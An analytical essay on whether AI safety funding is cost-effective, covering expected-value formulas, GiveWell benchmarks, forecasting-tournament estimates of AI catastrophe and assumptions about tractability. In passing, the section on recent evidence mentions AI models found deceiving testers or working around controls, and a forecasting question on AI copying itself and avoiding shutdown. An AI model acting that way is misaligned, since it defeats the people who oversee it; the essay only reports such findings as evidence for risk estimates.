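# Unverifiable parameters and the robustness of decisions about AI safety funding

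## What goes into an estimate, and which inputs cannot be checked

AI safety funding pays for work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe: research on making these systems behave as their developers intend, security at the companies that build them, and programmes that bring new people into the field. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 and mainly gives away the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

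People try to judge whether money for AI safety would do more good elsewhere by using cost-effectiveness estimates, as they do for vaccines or mosquito nets. For AI safety, these estimates depend on the probability of a catastrophe and on how far funding can reduce it, and nobody can measure either. An estimate can still guide a decision if every plausible value of its inputs leads to the same choice, in which case the decision is robust.

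### The standard estimate

Most estimates rely on expected value, the average outcome with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving 50 people has an expected value of five lives, the same as saving five people for certain. For a programme that aims to reduce AI risk, the usual calculation multiplies three numbers:

expected lives saved = p × f × V

Here p is the baseline risk, the probability of an AI catastrophe if nobody funds the programme. f is the relative risk reduction, the fraction of that risk that the programme removes, and it is negative if the programme increases the risk. V is the value at stake, which in this version is the number of lives the catastrophe would destroy. The product p × f is the absolute risk reduction, the fall in the probability of catastrophe. People usually quote it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

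An estimate of expected lives saved can guide a funding decision only when it is compared with what else the money could buy. Let C be the cost of the programme and b the benchmark, the cost per life saved of the best alternative. The alternative saves C / b lives for the same money, so on this reckoning the programme is the better choice when p × f × V is larger than C / b.

As an illustration, not a forecast, consider a programme that costs $100 million, where p is 5%, f is 0.1% and V is the roughly 8 billion people now alive. The absolute risk reduction is 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or half a basis point. Multiplying this by 8 billion gives 400,000 expected lives saved, at $250 each. At $5,000 per life, the same $100 million would save 20,000 lives, so the AI programme saves 20 times as many in expectation.

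The 400,000 is an expected value, and the programme is unlikely to save that number of people. On the simplest reading, the money saves everybody in one case out of 20,000 and makes no difference to anyone's survival in the rest. The alternative saves close to 20,000 people in nearly every case. Comparing the two by expected value leaves out this difference, and some people reject the comparison for that reason.

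Critics sometimes call AI safety a "Pascal's mugging", a case in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff seems to justify handing over one's wallet. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (Thornley, 2026) argues that a high probability of AI catastrophe does not rule this out, because the relevant probability is the chance that one's own effort averts the catastrophe, which the baseline risk alone does not give. In the running example, the baseline risk is 1 in 20 and the chance that the programme averts the catastrophe is 1 in 20,000. For a donor who contributes $1,000 of the programme's $100 million, the chance is 1 in 2 billion if effects scale evenly with money. The donor's margin over the alternative is still 20 to 1, since $1,000 saves four expected lives through the programme and a fifth of a life through the alternative. Whether a donor should act on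 such a small chance is a question about expected value itself, which a better estimate of p would not answer.

The formula also requires p and V to describe the same event. A forecaster's probability of catastrophe may include futures in which AI systems take control but most people survive. Multiplying that p by 8 billion deaths would overstate the loss. The example also counts every life equally, regardless of age, although the alternative mostly saves small children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person.

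### The benchmark

The $5,000 figure comes from global health. GiveWell is a nonprofit that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. Its *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, lists costs per life saved of $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash incentives for childhood vaccination and $5,500 for malaria nets, so $5,000 is towards the upper end of the range.

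These figures are averages over grants from 2022 through 2024, which GiveWell (2021, since updated) rounds up to the next $500 because its models cannot distinguish programmes that differ by only a few hundred dollars. Individual grants vary much more. In March 2024, GiveWell funded the same malaria medicine at about $3,500 per life saved in Borno, Nigeria, and at $6,500 in Togo.

Dividing total funding by expected lives saved gives a rough but similar figure. GiveWell directed $427 million in its 2025 reporting year and expects the money to save 86,000 lives, or one for every $4,965 (GiveWell, 2026). The true cost per life must be lower, because the $427 million covers every grant, while GiveWell counted lives saved only for grants aimed mainly at reducing mortality.

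In the running example, the choice of figure matters only a little. At $3,500 per life the margin falls from 20 to 14, and at $5,500 it rises to 22.

The benchmark can also change as funding grows. Funders fill the cheapest opportunities first, so later dollars buy less. In a hypothetical example from GiveWell, $1 million of nets in the worst-affected areas saves lives at $5,000 each, and the next $2 million, in areas with less malaria, saves them at $8,000 each. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced that Coefficient Giving has promised GiveWell's recommendations $4.5 billion from 2026 through 2028, and Reid expects the extra money to lower the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's marginal grants. GiveWell had already lowered its minimum for a grant from 8 times the value of its benchmark to 6 times. A grant that just meets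 the new minimum costs a third more per unit of benefit than one that just met the old one. If the $5,000 cost per life also rose by a third, the alternative would save 15,000 lives and the margin would widen to almost 27 to 1. A funder who raises the marginal cost of malaria prevention by spending more on it therefore makes the AI programme look better, even if the evidence about AI has not changed.

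### What makes an input unverifiable

An estimate for malaria nets also multiplies uncertain numbers, but one can do more about the uncertainty. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation*, a write-up of its $96 million grant for nets in four African countries, lists the inputs for Nigeria separately. For each, it gives a range from the 25th to the 75th percentile and the cost-effectiveness at either end, in multiples of handing out cash.

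| Input | Best guess | 25th to 75th percentile | Resulting cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per child under five reached | $20.20 | $15.15 to $25.25 | 20x to 12x |
| Share of those children who would have slept under a net anyway | 22% | 14% to 30% | 16x to 14x |
| Years of protection | 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.5 | 10x to 19x |
| Yearly malaria death rate under five | 0.68% | 0.34% to 1.02% | 7x to 22x |
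| Reduction in malaria deaths | 55% | 44% to 66% | 12x to 18x |

With $1 million, the programme reaches about 49,500 children, of whom about 38,500 would otherwise have slept without a net. Multiplying 38,500 by 1.2 years, 0.68% and 55% gives about 170 children who survive and would otherwise have died, at roughly $5,875 each. After GiveWell adds the older people whom nets save and makes several adjustments, the cost per life is about $4,300. This figure leaves out higher incomes later in life, which make up about 30% of the benefits in the model. Including them at GiveWell's weights would cut the running example's margin from 20 to about 14.

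The death rate is the least certain number in the table. Its range spans a factor of three, and the low end alone would put the grant below the 8x bar GiveWell applied at the time. But a better survey of child deaths in Nigeria would narrow the range.

Before making its largest grant, $276 million for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, GiveWell checked whether earlier net campaigns there had reduced child deaths. Campaigns reach different provinces at different times, so the analysis in GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* used a national household survey to compare families who lived fairly close together but on opposite sides of a province border, where only one side had recently received nets. Fewer children died on the side with nets. GiveWell then hired an independent researcher to repeat the analysis. According to GiveWell's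 *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), earlier campaigns had reduced malaria and child deaths by roughly as much as GiveWell had predicted.

An input is an unverifiable parameter if no available observation or experiment can determine its true value before the decision. The inputs to the AI estimate are unverifiable for different reasons.

The baseline risk can't be estimated by counting cases, as a child death rate can, because humanity will go through the arrival of very powerful AI only once. The outcome will come long after the money is spent, and even then it will be weak evidence about who had the right probability. Suppose one forecaster puts p at 5%, another puts it at 50%, and no catastrophe happens. The first gave that outcome a probability of 95% and the second 50%, so survival favours the first by less than 2 to 1.

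Nobody can directly measure f, the share of the risk that a programme removes, because that would require seeing the same world without the programme. There is also no similar place going through the arrival of AI without the programme that could serve as a comparison. Suppose a researcher could run copies of the world, half with the $100 million programme and half without, and the catastrophe rates were 4.995% and 5%. Telling these rates apart by ordinary statistical standards (a 5% chance of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect) would take about 300 million worlds in each half. Researchers can observe smaller things, such as whether a company adopts a safety technique that came out of the programme, but turning that into a fraction of the total risk requires judgement.

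Whether V can be checked depends on whom it counts. Demographers can count the living, so V is the best-known of the three inputs in the running example, provided that the catastrophe kills everyone. If V includes future generations, it depends on how many people would live over thousands of years or more, far longer than any funder could observe.

*What Is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety* (Hazem, 2026) cited the forecasting group Samotsvety as putting the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.75%. The group's 2022 estimate was 25%. A member of the group noticed the error, which was a factor of 33, and Hazem posted a correction. The error could be caught because Samotsvety had published its estimate. If the 25% is itself wrong by a factor of 33, there is no record to correct it against.

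Malaria estimates still contain unverifiable inputs. The $276 million grant will supply roughly two thirds of the money for net campaigns in the country, and a key uncertainty for GiveWell is whether other funders will spend less on malaria because it is spending more. That depends on what they would have spent without the grant, which is the same kind of counterfactual that makes f so hard to estimate. GiveWell's overall estimate for the grant ranges from 5.4 times its benchmark at the 25th percentile to 20.8 times at the 75th, and the lower figure is below its current bar of 6.

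The AI estimate depends more on inputs that cannot be checked than the Nigerian one does. In the Nigerian example, GiveWell subtracts 15% for the reaction of other funders, and varying that adjustment across GiveWell's range moves the result only from 13x to 17x. The whole AI estimate depends on p and f. If f is 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the estimate falls from 400,000 lives to 40,000, and a survey could not determine which value is right.

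Evidence and argument can make some values of p or f much more plausible than others, and forecasters with good records on other questions deserve some weight. This still leaves a range of plausible values, often a wide one. The uncertainty matters for the decision if that range includes a switching value, a point at which the preferred decision changes.

### Three decisions

That question cannot be answered without specifying the decision. Arguments about AI safety funding tend to conflate three decisions that need different inputs.

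One decision is whether to give to AI safety or to another cause, as in the running example. It requires p, f, V and b together. Coefficient Giving faces this decision on a large scale, since it planned to give $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations in 2026 as well as over $1 billion to AI safety. Within global health, it tries to make the last dollar do equal good everywhere. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) sets a bar of $100 per year of healthy life and converts it into GiveWell's units to see where money should shift. (A child who gains fifty healthy years would meet that bar at $5,000.) It offers no such conversion between health and AI safety, which would require the unverifiable inputs.

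The strength of the case for AI safety also depends on the alternative. A case that holds up well against malaria nets may not hold up against work to prevent engineered pandemics, where nobody can check the baseline risk or the relative risk reduction either.

Another decision is how much to spend on AI safety in total. A margin of 20 to 1 on the first $100 million does not show that the tenth $100 million is worth spending, because the best projects may already be funded by then. The answer depends on how quickly f falls as spending grows. If each further $100 million removes half as much risk as the one before, the margins run 20, 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625, and a funder who compares them with the same $5,000 benchmark should stop after $500 million. If each further $100 million removes 90% as much as the one before, the funder should go on to $2.9 billion. Both assumptions give the same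 margin for the first $100 million, so showing that AI safety beats malaria nets today does not establish whether a billion dollars a year is too much or too little.

The remaining decision is which AI safety project to fund. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. It also committed more than $70 million over two years to the research lab Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. A grantmaker who compares two projects of equal cost that act on the same risk multiplies both by the same p and the same V, so the ranking depends only on the ratio between their values of f. Two people can therefore agree on the ranking even if one thinks p is 1% and the other thinks it is 50%. But p and V may not cancel when the projects guard against different catastrophes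 or pay off in different futures. Coefficient Giving has a team that plans specifically for transformative AI within the next few years, and a grantmaker who weighs that team's projects against slower research has to estimate how likely transformative AI is to arrive that soon.

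## How likely an AI catastrophe is

Comparing AI safety with malaria nets requires an estimate of the baseline risk, and every such estimate is a judgement. Some people calculate it from other probabilities, such as the chance that very capable AI arrives by a certain date and the chance that people then lose control of it. Others give a single overall figure. Researchers collect these judgements through expert surveys and forecasting tournaments, in which participants study a set of questions, explain their reasoning and compete for prizes.

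Nobody can score estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe before the funding decision, as one can score a weather forecaster's repeated forecasts of a 70% chance of rain by counting the wet days. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. One could rely on people who have forecast well over shorter periods, but there is no good data on whether that skill carries over to long-range forecasts, according to a literature review cited in *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*.

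### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest forecasting tournament on these risks, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions up to about two years ahead, or experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. They made individual forecasts, then discussed them in teams and tried to change each other's minds. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2023) explains that the organisers could not pay participants for accurate forecasts about 2100, so they tried out bonuses for persuasive explanations and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts.

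The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) lists 95% confidence intervals of 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters and 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts. These intervals allow for chance in who took part, but not for the possibility that a whole group is wrong.

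The experts were not a random sample of their professions. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement wrote that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Either fact could mean that the remaining experts were more worried than their colleagues. The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk from every source, but that skill is different from predicting events.

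### The survey of AI researchers

In October 2023, Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, the largest survey of its kind at the time. They asked random subsets of respondents different versions of a question about the likelihood of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% for the version about future AI advances causing this outcome and 10% for the version about human inability to control advanced AI causing it.

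A catastrophe caused by loss of control is one kind of catastrophe caused by AI, so it can't be more probable than AI catastrophe in general. Different people answered each version of the question, and some of the gap may be due to chance. But a careful respondent could presumably have given either answer, so one should read only limited meaning into the difference between 5% and 10%. As Grace and colleagues point out, the respondents are experts in AI research and may lack general forecasting skill. Many may also know little about the relevant arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey, found that many AI experts had limited exposure to core ideas in AI safety.

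The estimate depends even more on who answers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience of an event at Harvard University answered nearly the same question, and their median answer before the event was around 50%. The paper also reports that the researchers' mean answer to the original question was 16.2%, more than three times their median. A funder who considers every respondent equally likely to be right should use the mean, because the estimate of lives saved is proportional to p. Using the mean instead of the median would more than triple that estimate without any new evidence about AI.

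The format of the answer can have a far larger effect. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked members of the public how likely human extinction was by 2100. The median was 5% among those who answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million among those who answered in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) drew attention to this 750,000-fold gap. In reply to a similar comment, an employee of the institute said that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible, since they had thought about the subject before or were used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could change an estimate a great deal.

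AI Impacts repeated its researcher survey in 2024 but had not yet published the results when it released its *FAQ* on the survey's methods in October 2025. The tournament and the 2023 survey therefore remain the usual sources for a baseline risk, although both predate most of the AI systems now in use.

### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of the institute's standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the risk of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The estimates depended heavily on how fast AI improves. The median expert put the risk at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and at 1%, 5% and 10% if AI can match or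 surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the probability of a catastrophe of this size by 2100 at 2.13%, and domain experts put it at 12%. The 2026 forecasts cover almost the same range, but they came from different people, and each assumes a particular speed of progress. To get a single p from the 2026 forecasts, a funder has to decide how likely each scenario is. If the funder ignores everything between the two scenarios, p is 6% when they are equally likely and 8% when rapid progress has a probability of 75%.

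The risk can therefore rise even if neither conditional forecast changes. In spring 2026 the panel's experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they had nine months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If they also consider the rapid scenario more likely, p rises too.

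Superforecasters don't always give lower probabilities than experts. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, while the median expert gave 62%. The two groups' disagreement in 2022 was about whether AI would destroy humanity, and someone can think that very unlikely while expecting AI to do serious harm.

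### When the two camps argued

The disagreement did not shrink when both sides had time to talk during the tournament. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion had moved neither side much, although participants could earn money by persuading others.

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and a single subject. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts in the field, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

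The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the debate contributed little to this small convergence. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

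The two groups agreed on a good deal. Both thought AI would probably surpass humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. They also gave fairly similar chances, 30% and 40% respectively, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes within the next thousand years. They disagreed mostly about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

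The two groups' dates rested on different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans spread across the continents and large mammals died out. There is no agreed method for deciding which starting point is the better guide to AI. The tournament offers some evidence that participants' general outlook influenced their estimates, since those who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for nuclear weapons and biological threats.

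Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they do not expect to be proved wrong soon. In the tournament, participants who were very worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were. This pattern is consistent with the suspicion, but also with the worried participants being right about a danger that arrives late.

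### Whether past accuracy helps

By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions in the tournament had resolved, making it possible to check whether the more accurate forecasters held a particular view of the long-run risk. The correlations between accuracy on these shorter-range questions and forecasts of long-run risk were all close to zero.

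The superforecasters and the experts both expected too little progress in AI, and the superforecasters were further off. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the experts had given it 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with the experts' 24.6%. But the experts were more mistaken about green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, where they expected too much progress. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

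The forecasting errors on AI are a reason to give less weight to any low estimate that depends on slow progress. They don't show how much to raise the estimate, because a sceptic can accept that AI will improve quickly and still doubt that it will kill everybody. A funder who relied on the forecasters with the best record would still face a wide range of views. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, but funders will have given out much of the money now under discussion by then.

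### Which catastrophe, and by when

The forecasts also describe different events.

| Forecasters | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 12% |
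| Sceptics, after debate in 2023 | AI causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants, after debate in 2023 | AI causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | 20% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| Panel experts, 2026, slow progress | AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% |
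| Panel experts, 2026, rapid progress | AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 10% |

The superforecasters thought the death of a tenth of humanity more than five times as likely as extinction, and the AI experts thought it four times as likely. The 2023 debate defined "unrecoverable collapse" strictly, as the world economy staying below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. When the organisers asked about the death of more than 60% of people within five years, the sceptics' median estimate was 1%, about eight times their median for existential catastrophe.

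An AI takeover that most people survived would not count as a catastrophe under the debate's definition, even if humanity lost control of the future. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought extinction perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. Samotsvety's 25% estimate was for a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend. That figure is too high for the running example unless such a takeover is certain to kill everyone.

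The deadline matters because a programme can only prevent a catastrophe that happens after it starts to work and while its effects last. In the panel's rapid scenario, the risk is 10% by 2100, and half of that falls after 2050. A safety technique that developers will have abandoned by 2050 could reduce at most the 5% risk before then, while research that later work builds on might reduce the whole 10%.

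The forecasts also differ in their assumptions about efforts to prevent a catastrophe. The Harvard question asked about "unimpeded" AI, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists this wording among the possible reasons for the audience's high answers. Most forecasters who get no such instruction probably account for the safety work and regulation they expect. Three of the concerned participants lowered their estimates because they had started to expect more of these efforts.

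For a funding decision, p should account for safety work that will go ahead anyway, but not the programme under consideration. Suppose the risk would be 10% without any safety work and existing work cuts it to 5%. A funder who uses 10% to evaluate the next $100 million programme will overestimate its effect by a factor of two. An ordinary forecast already accounts for the programme if the forecaster expects it to go ahead, but this makes little difference if the programme removes only 0.1% of the risk.

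### What recent evidence can settle

The Forecasting Research Institute traced much of the disagreement in the 2023 debate to four questions: how soon AI will far exceed human abilities, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears on some of these questions.

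The Olympiad result and a test by METR both bear on the speed of progress. METR measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. In May 2026 it found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. The median expert on the institute's panel had predicted a figure of 3.4 hours for the end of the year.

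Official safety tests provide some evidence about the goals that AI systems develop. If testers find a model deceiving them or working around their controls, its developer's training methods have failed in at least one case. This finding should raise estimates of how likely the same failure is in more capable systems. But it comes from a particular model under test conditions, and developers may correct the fault or catch the behaviour before it does serious harm. The finding also provides little evidence about whether an AI with bad goals could defeat every human effort to stop it.

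The same event can raise one part of the estimate and lower another. Anthropic chose to withhold its Mythos model for a time, and some of the panel's forecasters took this as a sign that AI had reached a dangerous level of capability. The decision also showed a developer holding back a product for safety. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This could be evidence that the danger is larger, that the government is willing to act, or both.

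The 2023 debate produced a rough measure of how much such evidence could reduce disagreement. Participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself without human help and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

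The institute's illustration of a highly informative question shows why so much disagreement would remain. A concerned person who starts at 25% thinks there is a 20% chance of an answer that would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and otherwise it would rise to 29.7%. A sceptic who starts at 1% would move to 3.4% after one answer and 0.4% after the other. Even if each received the answer that brought them closest to the other's view, the concerned person's estimate would still be almost twice the sceptic's. They would also usually need answers to different questions, because the concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics looked for lethal technologies or AI systems seeking power in harmful ways.

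### Whether the exact figure matters

Some people who work on AI risk think that trying to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe precisely is mostly wasted effort. They argue that a 1% chance of existential catastrophe from AI this century is enough to make it the most important existential risk, because nuclear war, pandemics and other threats each seem less likely than that to end civilisation. They also think mostly the same projects would be worthwhile at 1% as at 99%, since the field should try many approaches quickly in either case.

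A participant in the 2023 debate similarly saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity dies. The tournament results give this view some support. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks, the superforecasters and the experts both gave the largest share to AI, even though they disagreed about how likely an AI catastrophe was.

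One objection is that people disagree about whether the figure reaches 1%. The tournament's superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.38%, with a confidence interval whose upper bound is 0.75%, and the sceptics in the debate ended with an estimate of 0.12%. On these estimates, the argument fails at its first step, and no available evidence can force these forecasters to accept it.

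Its conclusion about the ranking of risks could still hold if the probability is below 1%, because a ranking depends on how AI compares with other threats. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.074%, about a fifth of their figure for AI. For catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity, though, they put nuclear weapons at 4% and AI at 2.13%. By these estimates, AI ranks above nuclear war if the goal is to prevent extinction, but below it if the goal is to prevent mass death. Where a dollar does more good also depends on how much money can reduce each risk.

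The argument is strongest for choosing between two AI safety projects that act on the same risk, because p cancels out. It is much weaker for a government deciding whether to delay a powerful AI system. Delay also postpones whatever good the system would do, and a 1% risk might not justify a delay that a 50% risk clearly would. The argument fails for a donor choosing between AI safety and malaria nets, because the running example's margin of 20 to 1 drops to about 1.5 to 1 at the superforecasters' figure and below 1 to 1 at the sceptics'.

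## How much of the risk money can remove

A donor who accepts a high baseline risk still has to ask whether money can lower it. In Thornley's example, God will flip a coin at the end of time to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell. A stranger offers to fix the coin in exchange for a passer-by's wallet, and insists that this is not a Pascal's mugging, because the chance of hell is 50%. The passer-by should keep the wallet, since handing it over will almost certainly not affect the coin.

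A high p can also go with a low f. If making advanced AI safe is close to impossible, a catastrophe is likely and research will do little to prevent it. *Have we already lost?* (2026) asks whether catastrophe is already likely and effectively outside the AI safety community's control. It answers no, although its author has become more pessimistic about the plan the community had in 2024.

Thornley thinks an individual's chance of averting catastrophe is high enough to act on, because the outcome is still open and almost anyone is at most about four acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company, so influence can pass along the chain. This is a good reason to think the chance is larger than the one in the alley, but it doesn't establish how large, and a donor choosing between AI safety and malaria nets needs a number for f. If each person in a chain of four has a 10% chance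 of persuading the next, the message gets through one time in 10,000. At 1% per step, it gets through one time in 100 million. In either case, the leader must then do something that works.

### A fixed percentage per doubling

One method assumes that each doubling of the total effort on a problem removes the same percentage of what remains. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, uses that percentage to compare the world's problems. On its scale, doubling the resources might cut the damage by 10% to 100% where progress is easy and by only 1% where it is slow. The assumption implies diminishing returns. If going from $500 million to $1 billion removes 5% of the risk, removing 5% of the remaining risk takes another $1 billion, and the step after that takes $2 billion.

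The case for this assumption rests mostly on ignorance. Suppose a problem is solved once total effort passes some threshold, and nobody knows whether that threshold is a million dollars, a billion or a trillion. If the threshold is equally likely to fall within any doubling of effort, every doubling has the same chance of solving the problem. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) takes a 10% chance per doubling as its baseline and argues that most problems worth considering lie within a factor of ten of it in either direction, which would still leave a range from 1% to 100%.

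Knowledge of a particular problem can also overturn the assumption. One commenter on that essay gave the example of a Covid vaccine. Doubling a budget of $1 million would have achieved almost nothing, because $2 million could not pay for distribution to billions of people, but doubling a budget of $100 billion would have made a real difference. AI safety may have similar thresholds. A researcher worth a hundred others might still have no chance of solving the problem without a whole organisation.

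For AI safety, the usual figure is 5% to 10% per doubling. Hazem used 5% in a calculator for comparing careers and credited the range to a comment on a forum post, *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* (Taylor, 2022). Taylor had assumed a 10% chance that researchers would avert a disaster that was otherwise coming, and divided it by the expected number of researchers. The commenter objected that this gives the average effect of a researcher, while someone choosing a career needs to know the effect of adding one more, and argued that a field of 500 people would have much more than half the chance of success of a field of 1,000. The commenter suggested spreading the effect over doublings, and said the results would be similar to Taylor's but a bit smaller if a doubling were worth 5% to 10%.

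The commenter first assumed this figure to compare two ways of doing a calculation, and gave no evidence for it. Hazem says that nobody has measured it, and that this assumption largely determines whether the whole field reduces the risk by 0.03 or 3 percentage points.

Converting a percentage per doubling into f also requires an estimate of the total spending that the new money adds to. If that total is $1 billion, the running example's $100 million raises it by 10%, or about 0.14 of a doubling. At 5% per doubling, f is then 0.7%, seven times the value in the running example. But other funders will keep spending before any catastrophe. If the total will reach $10 billion by then, the same $100 million adds 1%, and f falls to 0.07%. A total of that size is plausible at Coefficient Giving's current rate of spending. For early money, f might still be higher than this, because early money can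 attract later money.

The programme might also have gone ahead without the donor. Hazem's calculator counts only 30% of a new researcher's work, on the assumption that someone else would probably have done the rest. Hazem calls the 30% a judgement call. Similarly, if Coefficient Giving would have paid for the programme anyway, the donor has in effect paid for whatever Coefficient Giving does with the money it saves.

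### Working down from the whole field

Nuño Sempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, starts from the AI safety community as a whole, because the effect of a single researcher is too small to picture. The calculation, which Sempere made some years before publishing it, has four inputs:

- The community has removed between 0.01 and 2 percentage points of existential risk.
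- It has between 300 and 10,000 members.
- Each costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year.
- Each has worked for three to seven years so far.

Dividing the total cost by the risk removed gives between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion per basis point.

Published estimates of the cost of removing one basis point of risk span a factor of about 700, and much of that range comes from different assumptions about how much risk the work removes. For example, employing a thousand people at $100,000 a year for five years costs $500 million. If their work removes 2 percentage points of risk, or 200 basis points, each basis point costs $2.5 million. If it removes only one basis point, that basis point costs $500 million, or 200 times as much. Headcount varies by a factor of 33, and pay and years of work by little more than 2 each.

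Taking every input at its most extreme would give a wider range, from about $0.3 million to $10.5 billion. Sempere's range is narrower because it comes from random draws, in which all four inputs are rarely extreme at once. If each input range covers the middle 90% of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the risk removed accounts for about two thirds of the variance in the result and the headcount for most of the rest. The range would still span a factor of about 225 if the headcount were known exactly, compared with a factor of 40 if the risk removed were known instead.

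80,000 Hours' *How to make a difference* puts the number of people working on AI alignment and control at around 1,000, and Hazem cites a count of about 1,100 that includes non-technical staff. But a headcount can miss a lot of money. Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2024 and 2025 alone come to $519 million, slightly more than the round-number estimate of what the entire field costs.

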